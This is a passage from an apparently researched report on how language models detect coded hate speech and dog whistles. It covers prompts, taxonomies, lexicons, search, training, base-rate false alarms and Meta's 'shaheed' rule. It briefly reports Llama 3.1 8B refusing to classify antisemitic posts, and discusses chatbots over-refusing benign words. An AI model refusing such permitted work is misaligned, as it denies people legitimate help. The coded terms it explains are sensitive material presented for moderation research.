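| Llama 3.1 70B, Guided-CoT, one answer | 67 | 78 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Guided-CoT, majority of 30 answers | 68 | 78 | 73 |

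The prompt produced fewer false alarms but slightly more misses than fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues designed the prompt using the same dataset they tested it on, so it may do less well on other posts.

A definition needs little upkeep, but the longer reasoning takes more computation for each judgement. Llama 3.1 70B's average answer grew from 134 to 372 tokens (words or parts of words). Generating thirty answers per tweet takes about 11,000 tokens and raises F1 by one point. But the guided prompt nearly eliminated refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, which had sometimes treated a request to classify antisemitism as a request to write it.

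Some errors remained under every prompt. Llama 3.1 70B flagged a tweet that mocked the idea of George Soros controlling all Jews, and another in which a typing error turned "likes" into a slur. The model reacted to suspicious words even when a prompt told it to consider the writer's purpose.

### A list of the ways people hide meanings

Firoozfar and colleagues developed a taxonomy of 11 classes and 33 subclasses that sorts coded expressions by how a reader recovers the meaning. One class covers fixed rules, such as replacing letters with numbers. Another, the closest to dog whistles, covers ordinary words to which a group has given a new meaning. The juice box emoji belongs to a subclass of pictures whose names sound like the hidden word.

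They added the taxonomy to the prompts of three models from 2026 and compared it with four older taxonomies and with no taxonomy. On their 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky, macro-F1 with the new taxonomy was higher than with the best older one by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 1.3 for Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for DeepSeek V4. Compared with no taxonomy, the gains were 6.8, 1.4 and 3.2 points, respectively.

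The models also received the same prompts, unchanged, with 800 Chinese reviews from the "newspaper eat" study, about half of them coded. The table shows precision and recall for coded texts, in per cent, first without the taxonomy and then with it.

| Model | English precision | English recall | Chinese precision | Chinese recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.9 → 86.3 | 60.3 → 77.2 | 88.2 → 93.7 | 17.1 → 41.6 |
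| Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1 → 81.9 | 71.9 → 80.2 | 83.0 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 84.8 → 86.0 | 66.9 → 73.4 | 76.3 → 95.2 | 11.5 → 25.5 |

Recall rose in all six cases, but precision fell in three. Precision fell further, from 79.1% to 70.7%, when GPT-5.4 had to pick out the coded expressions themselves in the English posts, though the share it found rose from 48.3% to 62.3%. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend the taxonomy for a first screening but advise against using it to remove posts automatically.

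The size of the gain also depended on the platform. With the newer taxonomy, GPT-5.4's macro-F1 was 12.1 points higher than with the best older one on Bluesky, but only 0.8 points higher on TikTok. An incomplete taxonomy can make recognition worse. On the English posts, GPT-5.4 scored lower with two of the older taxonomies than with none.

In Chinese, the taxonomy more than doubled recall for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, but DeepSeek V4 still missed about three quarters of the coded reviews. In the original study, the older DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 79% with a different prompt. Although the samples differed, the gap suggests that Firoozfar and colleagues' basic prompt was poorly suited to Chinese, and the taxonomy may have made up for some of that. These results concern disguised spelling, not dog whistles.

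With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4's recall on English posts rose from 58.7% to 95.2% for those that used ciphers and other fixed rules, but only from 56.2% to 71.1% for those that gave an ordinary sign a new meaning. These classes come from the taxonomy itself, which may favour it. The difference makes sense because a model that knows numbers can stand for letters can turn 444 into DDD even if it has never seen the code, although it still has to work out which slogan the letters stand for. Knowing that ordinary words can have hidden meanings doesn't help it work out which word has one or what the meaning is.

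A taxonomy should need less frequent updating than a lexicon because new codes often reuse old methods. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the English posts, 257 combined at least two methods. GPT-5.4 found 147 of these with the taxonomy and 101 without it. A new method would require revising the taxonomy, and Firoozfar and colleagues don't yet have a procedure for that. The taxonomy also doesn't distinguish hateful codes from harmless ones, so someone has to judge that separately.

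### An explanation of the term

A lexicon entry can supply a meaning that the model lacks. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, combined a language model with lexicons in English, French and Greek. When a listed word appears in a text, the model receives all the meanings in its entry and selects the one that seems to fit. The Greek word for "sister", for instance, can also mean "nun" or be an insult for a gay man.

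The same model also judges each text without the lexicon, and the system flags the text if either judgement is positive. The lexicon can therefore add correct flags, but it can't remove the model's false alarms and may add more. Liartis and colleagues report that the combined system outperformed the models alone on English, French and Greek tweets. They tested detection of hate speech in general, and their lexicons mainly cover slurs and other derogatory terms.

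The terms came from Wiktionary, which supplied 11,310 candidates in English, 3,749 in French and 965 in Greek. Claude Sonnet 3.7 helped filter the English and French terms and wrote the descriptions in all three languages. After filtering, 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries remained. Two legal experts checked every Greek entry and a tenth of the others, and were satisfied with more than 90%.

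This method makes a lexicon affordable to build, but only from words that volunteers have already marked as offensive. It would probably miss *Eiernockerl*, because dictionary editors have no reason to list it as an insult. The program also looks for the dictionary form of each word, so it can miss disguised spellings.

Adding dates takes more work. Franzese and colleagues started with 21,263 English entries from existing lists and ended with 19 words for which they could document both harmless and derogatory senses. They had dated quotations from Wiktionary but didn't filter by date, partly because there were too few. A team working on Hindi or Hausa will probably find even fewer.

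### Fresh search results

A model that can search the web doesn't depend on someone updating a lexicon. *New Terms, New Toxicity* tests this with SeTox, a detector for Chinese words that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning. Most of these words are insults, sexual slang or references to crime, with no link to organised extremism. One exception is "failed art student", which refers to Hitler in the same way as "the Austrian painter".

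The researchers first built a lexicon of 974 terms. They collected candidates from three websites that explain internet slang, existing datasets of toxic posts, and comments on the social network Weibo, where a small language model flagged suspicious words. They then searched Google for each candidate and used a larger model, Qwen3-Max, to assign the term to one of five risk categories or label it normal, based on the top nine results together. A term qualified only if the first page of results revealed a toxic meaning, which the researchers treat as evidence of public consensus.

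Qwen3-Max also wrote an entry for each term, with its old and new meanings, its origin and an example sentence. Four annotators checked the entries in two rounds, discussed disputed terms and corrected mistakes.

SeTox is a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers trained on 1,595 sentences. When it finds an unfamiliar or ambiguous term, it searches for the term, reads the results alongside the sentence, and gives a verdict with an explanation. It has no formula for weighing one source against another, so a joke page could influence the verdict as much as a news article. The verdict also depends on how the sentence uses the term. For example, "Android" has become an insult for people of supposedly low status, and SeTox recognised that meaning but correctly did not flag a sentence that didn't use the word as an insult.

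The table shows the percentage of 490 toxic sentences that each model detected. "Known" terms are those that the original Qwen2.5-7B could explain.

| Model | All toxic sentences | Known terms | Unknown terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training or search | 62.1 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| SeTox, trained without search | 87.6 | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| SeTox, trained with search | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 |
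| Gemini 3 Flash, no search | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.5 |

Of the 31 points that SeTox gained, only about five came from search and the rest came from training. Search added almost nine points for unknown terms and hardly any for known ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger and newer model, did nearly as well without search, probably because it had already learned many of the terms.

Precision rose from roughly 97% to 99.6%, as calculated from the published scores. SeTox wrongly flagged only two of the 134 harmless test sentences, but at that rate it would still wrongly flag about 150 of every 10,000 harmless posts. Its accuracy on ordinary toxic and harmless posts stayed at about 93%.

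Training alone produced a large gain, and the model can't simply have memorised the terms, because the researchers used 484 of the 974 terms for training and the other 490 for testing. Some of the gain probably came from the model flagging odd expressions more readily. For example, the version without search correctly flagged "ice deep underground", which sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill", but explained it as an insult for emotionally detached people.

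Search did help with terms too new for the model. "Spring mountain studies" comes from a television gala in February 2024 and mocks people who scheme at the expense of a group. Qwen2.5-7B's training data ends in October 2023, so it generated a false meaning and classified the sentence containing the term as harmless. SeTox looked the term up and flagged it.

However, the test heavily favoured search, because a term could enter the lexicon only if Google's first page of results revealed its toxic meaning. The 94.1% therefore applies to terms that are new to the model but already explained online. The test doesn't measure how SeTox would handle a code that only insiders understand, and it covers only Chinese.

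SeTox needs no manual updates to recognize a new meaning, but it has to run a search for each unfamiliar term. Its definition of toxicity may also need changing before anyone uses it elsewhere, because the researchers count politically sensitive language as unsafe. One of their examples is "river crab", a pun Chinese internet users make to mock censorship.

### Further training

The SeTox experiment shows that training can improve recognition without search, but the benefit depends heavily on the examples. Training helped DweshVaani with comments that mix Hindi and English. Further training on English extremist forums brought no reliable gain in French, and ten Chinese samples made GPT-4o-mini flag almost a third of harmless posts.

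The benefit of training can also fade over time. Franzese and colleagues cite earlier work in which hate speech models lost more than 10 to 15 points of macro-F1 on posts from a period far from their training data. A developer who relies on training has to keep collecting new posts, pay people to label them, and check for false alarms after each round of training.

### One sentence with three kinds of help

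*Zugvögel* ("migratory birds"), the invented German code for refugees, illustrates the difference between a definition and a lexicon entry. Suppose someone writes on 12 May 2026: "Am Bahnhof sitzen schon wieder Zugvögel" ("There are migratory birds sitting at the station again"). The table shows what a careful model could conclude from each kind of help.

| Help | What the model can conclude | Reasonable verdict |
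|---|---|---|
| None | Some birds are at the station | Harmless |
| A definition of hate that includes coded attacks on refugees | The sentence would be hateful if the birds stood for refugees, but there is no sign that they do | Probably harmless |
| A dated lexicon entry | Far-right Telegram channels used the word for refugees between 3 February and 28 June 2026 | Depends on where the post appeared |

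The entry shows that the term can have a coded meaning, but not that it has that meaning in a particular post. Suppose 60% of uses in the listed channels are coded, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. If the model's input shows that a post comes from one of those channels, the model should treat the post as probably coded and send it to a moderator. If the input contains only the sentence, the term is still far more likely to refer to birds.

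The dates help with older posts. The same sentence posted in May 2024 would predate the first known coded use by almost two years, which makes the ordinary meaning more likely. This isn't conclusive, because insiders may have used the code before the researcher noticed it.

A taxonomy would add little here, because almost any noun in the sentence could have a hidden meaning. Search could make the model more confident in the wrong reading, because a search for *Zugvögel* will return pages about birds until a newspaper or monitoring group explains the code.

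### When the term is new or help is scarce

None of these studies compared all the remedies on the same posts, so we can't use their scores to rank the remedies. The table is a judgement based on what each remedy supplies and on the results so far.

| Remedy | The term is new | The web says little in that language | No specialist is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition with guided questions | Helps if the text reveals the target or the writer's purpose | Still usable | Still usable, but misses codes that need inside knowledge |
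| Taxonomy | Helps most with codes that follow a rule | Still usable, but tested only in English and Chinese | Can suggest suspicious terms, but nobody can confirm them |
| Lexicon entry | No help until someone writes the entry | Works if specialists have evidence from the community | An existing entry helps, but nobody can reliably update it |
| Search | Helps once people have explained the term online | Likely to fail or mislead | Works if the public explanations are reliable |
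| Further training | May make the model more suspicious without teaching it the meaning | Needs labelled posts instead of explanations | Labels may repeat the annotators' ignorance of the code |

Search is probably the quickest remedy for a new German code that a newspaper has already explained. A taxonomy is a better choice for a new number code that nobody has explained, because the model may be able to apply the rule itself. Neither is likely to be enough for a reused word like *Zugvögel*, so someone who follows the community has to recognise the new meaning.

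Someone who knows the community has to check suspected codes before they go into a lexicon, but that person doesn't have to be an academic. A developer could collect candidates from native speakers and social media users, as the AfriHate team did with hateful words. Programs such as EarShot can also suggest candidates.

None of these remedies can reliably supply the meaning of a Hausa code that is new, unexplained online and unknown to everyone on the developer's team. A guided prompt might still catch a post that is openly hostile in other ways, but it will probably miss one whose only hostile element is the code. The developer would do better to spend the money on finding a Hausa speaker who knows the community than on longer prompts or more searches.

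## When is it a mistake to flag a coded term?

Flagging a coded term is clearly a mistake when the writer means it in its ordinary sense. For example, a moderator who learns the invented German code *Zugvögel* ("migratory birds"), which can mean refugees, may start to suspect posts about birds. Flagging can also be a mistake when the writer knows the coded sense, because people repeat codes to criticise, explain or mock them.

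| Use | Example | What helps a moderator recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word or number | Someone born in 1988 puts 88 in a username | The rest of the profile |
| Quotation and counter-speech | A user repeats a politician's code to object to it | The words around the quotation |
| Research and teaching | A teacher lists number codes for a class | The purpose of the list |
| Religious or everyday vocabulary | A mourner calls a dead relative *shaheed* ("martyr") | Who died, and how |
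| Reclaimed term | A lesbian page uses an old insult with pride | Who is speaking, and about whom |
| Code against censors | Chinese users write "river crab" to mock censorship | Whom the hidden meaning attacks |

Models have particular trouble with quotation. The smallest guard model that Sabadin and colleagues tested flagged about two thirds of the sentences that quote hate to oppose it. German annotation guides address this by having annotators record whether the writer approves of the antisemitic idea, which a plain "hateful or not" label doesn't capture.

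Reclaimed terms are usually open slurs, not dog whistles, but they show how a model can learn to flag a word without learning to distinguish its harmful and harmless uses. In the English original of Multilingual HateCheck, four classifiers correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. They labelled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained many examples of it.

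Human reviewers make the same mistake. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* describes a Brazilian post with photographs of older lesbian couples and the word *sapatão*, a former insult that many lesbians in Brazil now use with pride. Meta removed the post as hate speech, although its rules allow people to use slurs about themselves in a positive way. The image that Meta's reviewers singled out didn't contain the word. Meta restored the post after its Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds, took up the case.

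Dissidents' codes are the hardest to separate from extremists' codes by form alone. The nineteenth-century Russian satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin used allegory to get criticism past the tsar's censors and called it "Aesopian language", after Aesop's fables. Writers under Soviet rule continued the practice. Their allegories worked like dog whistles, so a model that only detects hidden meanings would flag both the satirist and the neo-Nazi. To distinguish them, it has to decode the term and judge its target. The Chinese detector SeTox makes this a practical concern, because its researchers counted politically sensitive language as unsafe.

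### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 100,000 posts contain a term and 1 in 1,000 of them uses it in its coded sense. Suppose also that a model detects the coded sense with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate.

| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Coded | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

Precision = 90 / 2,088 = 4.3%

The model makes about 22 false flags for every correct one. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%. Searching channels where coded use is more common helps more. If one use in ten is coded, the same model's precision is 83%, because 100,000 posts would yield 9,000 correct flags and 1,800 false ones.

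Real platforms are closer to the first case. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 of the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 from each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, and the share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. These figures cover all kinds of hate speech, so coded hate must be rarer.

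The researchers tested Google's Perspective filter, published hate speech classifiers and two small language models. They scored them by average precision, which summarises a model's precision across all levels of recall. Their mean score was 87.2% on HateCheck's artificial sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this drop is due to the base-rate effect, since average precision falls when hateful posts are rarer. But the models also mistook rudeness for hate. Of the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful, about a third were only offensive, for example because they insulted someone without attacking a group.

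More training data didn't guarantee a better result. English had the most data, but its best model scored 10.1%, compared with 10.2% for Arabic and 37.7% for French. Tonneau and colleagues found that models did better where academic datasets covered the same targets of hate as real posts.

Human review reduces false alarms but takes a lot of work. If moderators read the 1% of tweets that a model rated most hateful, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English alone.

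Newer models may do much better than these, which all date from 2024 or earlier, and platforms have private models and data about their users. However, even the 9.4% may make the models look better at handling coded language than they are, because the annotators may have missed the same codes as the models.

### Meta and the word *shaheed*

Meta used to remove every post that used *shaheed* to describe someone on its unpublished list of dangerous people and organisations, because it treated the word as praise. The list is at least as extensive as the US government's lists of terrorists and major drug traffickers, and Meta estimates that *shaheed* probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase. Extremists do use the word as praise, but they do so openly, so it isn't really a dog whistle. Moderators still have to tell one sense of the word from another, as they do with coded terms.

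The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) explains why "martyr" is a poor translation of *shaheed*. The word is also a given name, and Arabic speakers use it for people who die in accidents, in disasters or as victims of terrorism. New Zealand's government used the plural for the people murdered in the Christchurch mosque attacks.

Meta's rule applied only when a post used "shaheed" for someone on its list of dangerous individuals, but it still covered harmless posts. It would have removed a complaint about potholes in a street named after a listed "shaheed", or a human rights campaigner's post condemning a state for executing such a person without trial. Meta normally lets people report on, neutrally discuss or condemn those on its list, but it made no such exceptions for this word. Removals also counted as severe strikes, which lead more quickly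 to the loss of an account.

Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020, couldn't agree on a replacement, and asked the Board for advice in February 2023. The Board recommended in March 2024 that Meta remove such a post only if it breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a stated intention to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an attack or other event that Meta has designated as violent

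Even then, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation should apply. Meta had suggested six signals, but the Board considered some, such as military language, too broad.

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Board delayed its opinion and commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas. This is good evidence that most people use the word innocently, but weaker evidence about the posts Meta's rule covered. Nearly all the posts studied described Palestinian casualties without mentioning anyone on the list, and the researchers couldn't see posts Meta had removed.

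Critics feared that a looser rule on "shaheed" would gradually make terrorism seem normal. *Shaheed* (2024), by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, objects that the Oversight Board's approach would let prohibited content stay up. The Board accepted that individual cases linked a desire for martyrdom to violence, but it found no research showing that using the word causes violence. This lack of research doesn't prove that the word is harmless. Even so, the Board gave more weight to the ban's known harm to free expression, particularly for Arabic speakers, because Meta could still remove posts that glorify violence.

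Meta then tested the narrower list of signals on real posts. Its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) reports that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content. On 2 July 2024, Meta promised to adopt the recommendation in full. The Combat Antisemitism Movement accused Meta of "double standards", according to TRT World's *Soon to be repealed*.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) confirms that the blanket ban has ended. The Board's data team compared posts with over 50,000 views from March to August 2024 and from October 2024 to April 2025, and found that the daily number containing the word was 19.5% higher in the later period. The new rule may well have contributed to the increase, but events in the news may have too, and the figure doesn't show how many of the additional posts praised violence.

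In November 2024, Meta began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand their dialect, according to Meta (2025). But it has declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language and dropped the idea of tracking hate by target, such as antisemitic or anti-Muslim content. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often Meta wrongly removes Arabic posts or how much hate it misses.

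Complaints about the wider policy on dangerous people and organisations continue. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a study of 3,520 cases that users submitted to the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh between 2021 and 2025. Meta cited this policy in 57.2% of the cases where it gave a reason. The sample isn't representative because users chose to submit their cases, and the period covers both the old rule and the new one, so the study can't show whether the change helped.

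### Words or behaviour?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and missed harm both come from classifying messages by their vocabulary. A system that does this will flag harmless messages that share words with abuse and miss abuse that uses ordinary words. They propose looking at what a message does. If an unknown adult writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old, the message isolates the child. An older sibling might write the same words about a surprise present, so a system has to take into account who is writing to whom.

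They expect this approach to work more evenly across languages, because people threaten, isolate and deceive one another in every language but use different words to do it. Their experiments test only current systems, not the proposed approach. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the systems did reliably worse than individual native speakers at separating hateful sentences from similar harmless ones. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

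Their results also show why it's important to count both kinds of error. The word list they tested flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, so it looks perfectly fair if you count only false positives. It also missed all the implicit hate, because the sentences were in Latin letters and the list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari.

The behavioural half of the argument therefore remains a hypothesis. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that a system would still need to understand each language, and that judging whole conversations means analysing more of people's private speech.

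A stronger objection is that moderators who wait for an explicit threat will miss coded incitement, in which writers rely on the audience to supply the threat. The cauliflower pictures from Nagpur, for example, alluded to a massacre without any explicit threat. Missing such posts can lead to severe harm. An assessment that Facebook commissioned found that before 2018 the company hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Meta had failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Both findings concern communities whose languages automated systems handle poorly, though neither is specifically about codes.

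This objection shows that Sabadin and colleagues' idea is hard to apply to dog whistles. A picture of a cauliflower reads as a threat to Muslims only to people who know about the massacre, so a system can't recognise the behaviour without first decoding the image. The objection doesn't refute their argument, though, because they don't propose waiting for explicit threats and they count missed harm as a failure.

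The objection is stronger against the Board's rule for *shaheed*. A post that honours a dead attacker without showing a weapon or mentioning an attack may stay up, even if his supporters understand it as a call to imitate him. During an outbreak of violence, that risk may justify sending more of these ambiguous posts to reviewers who know the local codes. It doesn't justify removing them automatically, because more than 95% of the removals would be wrong at the rates in the base-rate example.

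### Who decides that a political word is a dog whistle?

People who want stricter moderation point out that a speaker's denial proves little, because dog whistles are designed to be deniable. Their opponents reply that if denial counts for nothing, anyone can attribute a hidden meaning to a rival's words and the rival cannot disprove it. Both are right, so the decision to flag a term has to rest on evidence other than the accusation and the denial.

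The amount of evidence should depend on the consequences. The table is a judgement, not an existing standard.

| Decision | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|
| Add a term to a lexicon | Dated examples in which insiders rely on the hidden meaning, judged by people who know the community, and a note of ordinary uses |
| Send a post to a moderator | The term and some sign of the coded sense, such as the account, the date or the post it answers |
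| Remove a post | Context that makes the ordinary meaning implausible, and no sign of quotation or criticism |
| Punish the writer by law | Proof of intent and likely harm, which the accused can challenge in court |

Sellner's book is enough evidence to list *Remigration* as a word with a wider in-group meaning, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses the word wants to expel citizens. To find out how people understand the word, researchers would need a survey like the Swedish one on *återvandring*.

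The choice of judges also matters. The Oversight Board received 101 public comments on *shaheed*, of which 72 came from the United States and Canada and only 15 from the Middle East and North Africa. It partly made up for this with regional discussions, including some for Southwest Asia and North Africa. A panel judging a contested party-political word should also include people with different politics and publish its evidence so that others can dispute it.

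People can agree on what a term means but disagree about whether it is hate, because they define hate differently. HateDay, by Tonneau and colleagues, counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and these make up 66% of the hate in its German sample. A definition that protected only groups such as religions and ethnicities would exclude them. HateDay also warns that detectors must separate political hate from political criticism, partly because governments can misuse hate speech laws for censorship.

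Human rights standards demand more of states than of companies because a state can fine or imprison a speaker and may also be the target of the speech. One UN expert whom the Board cites would allow states to restrict expression on national security grounds only if the speaker intends to incite imminent violence, the words are likely to incite it, and the connection between the words and the violence is direct and immediate. A dog whistle would rarely meet that test. The Board accepts that a private company may set stricter rules, but the UN's expert on freedom of expression says the company should explain the difference in advance.

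The line between state and company is less clear in practice, because Meta's list incorporates the US government's designations. An American decision about who is a terrorist therefore affects what people can post in Arabic or Urdu. Users can't see the list, which makes the rule hard to follow. The Board also notes that people who live under a designated group may speak of it respectfully for their own safety, and a moderator could mistake that caution for praise.

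Governments can also ask Meta to remove legal posts for breaking the company's own rules. Meta promised in 2022 to publish the number of such requests, but by mid-2025 it was still building a system to count them. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how often governments call their critics "extremist" to get their posts removed.

### Flagging a post and answering a user

A chatbot faces the same ambiguity as a moderator, but its errors have different consequences.

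| | Platform flags a post | Chatbot refuses a request |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | The writer may lose the post or the account | The user gets no help but can often explain and try again |
| Cost of a miss | A coded post stays online | The chatbot writes new coded material |
| Available context | Profile, date, replies and audience | The conversation, but often little about the user |
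| Alternative to a firm decision | Ask a human reviewer | Ask the user, or give a limited answer |

A guard model that suits a chatbot may be wrong for deciding which posts a platform deletes. The smallest Qwen3Guard model flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the eleven languages when Sabadin and colleagues counted its "controversial" label as a flag. A chatbot's operator might use that label to trigger a clarifying question, but a platform that used it to delete posts would silence many of the people who object to hate.

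The base-rate problem also applies to chatbots. Nearly everyone who asks for an egg dumpling recipe wants to cook, so a chatbot that refused whenever it saw *Eiernockerl* would almost always be wrong. It could instead apply the principle behind the Board's rule for *shaheed* and require a further sign before refusing. For example, it can write an ordinary caption for a photograph of dumplings, but should decline if the user adds that the caption is for "the painter's birthday".

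Some extremists will leave out the further sign and get their caption. That seems acceptable if the alternative is refusing everyone else, since the caption is a single cheerful line about food that they could easily have written themselves. It would be different if someone asked for hundreds of variations to post from different accounts on 20 April, because the chatbot would then be helping with a campaign, and the request itself is grounds for suspicion.
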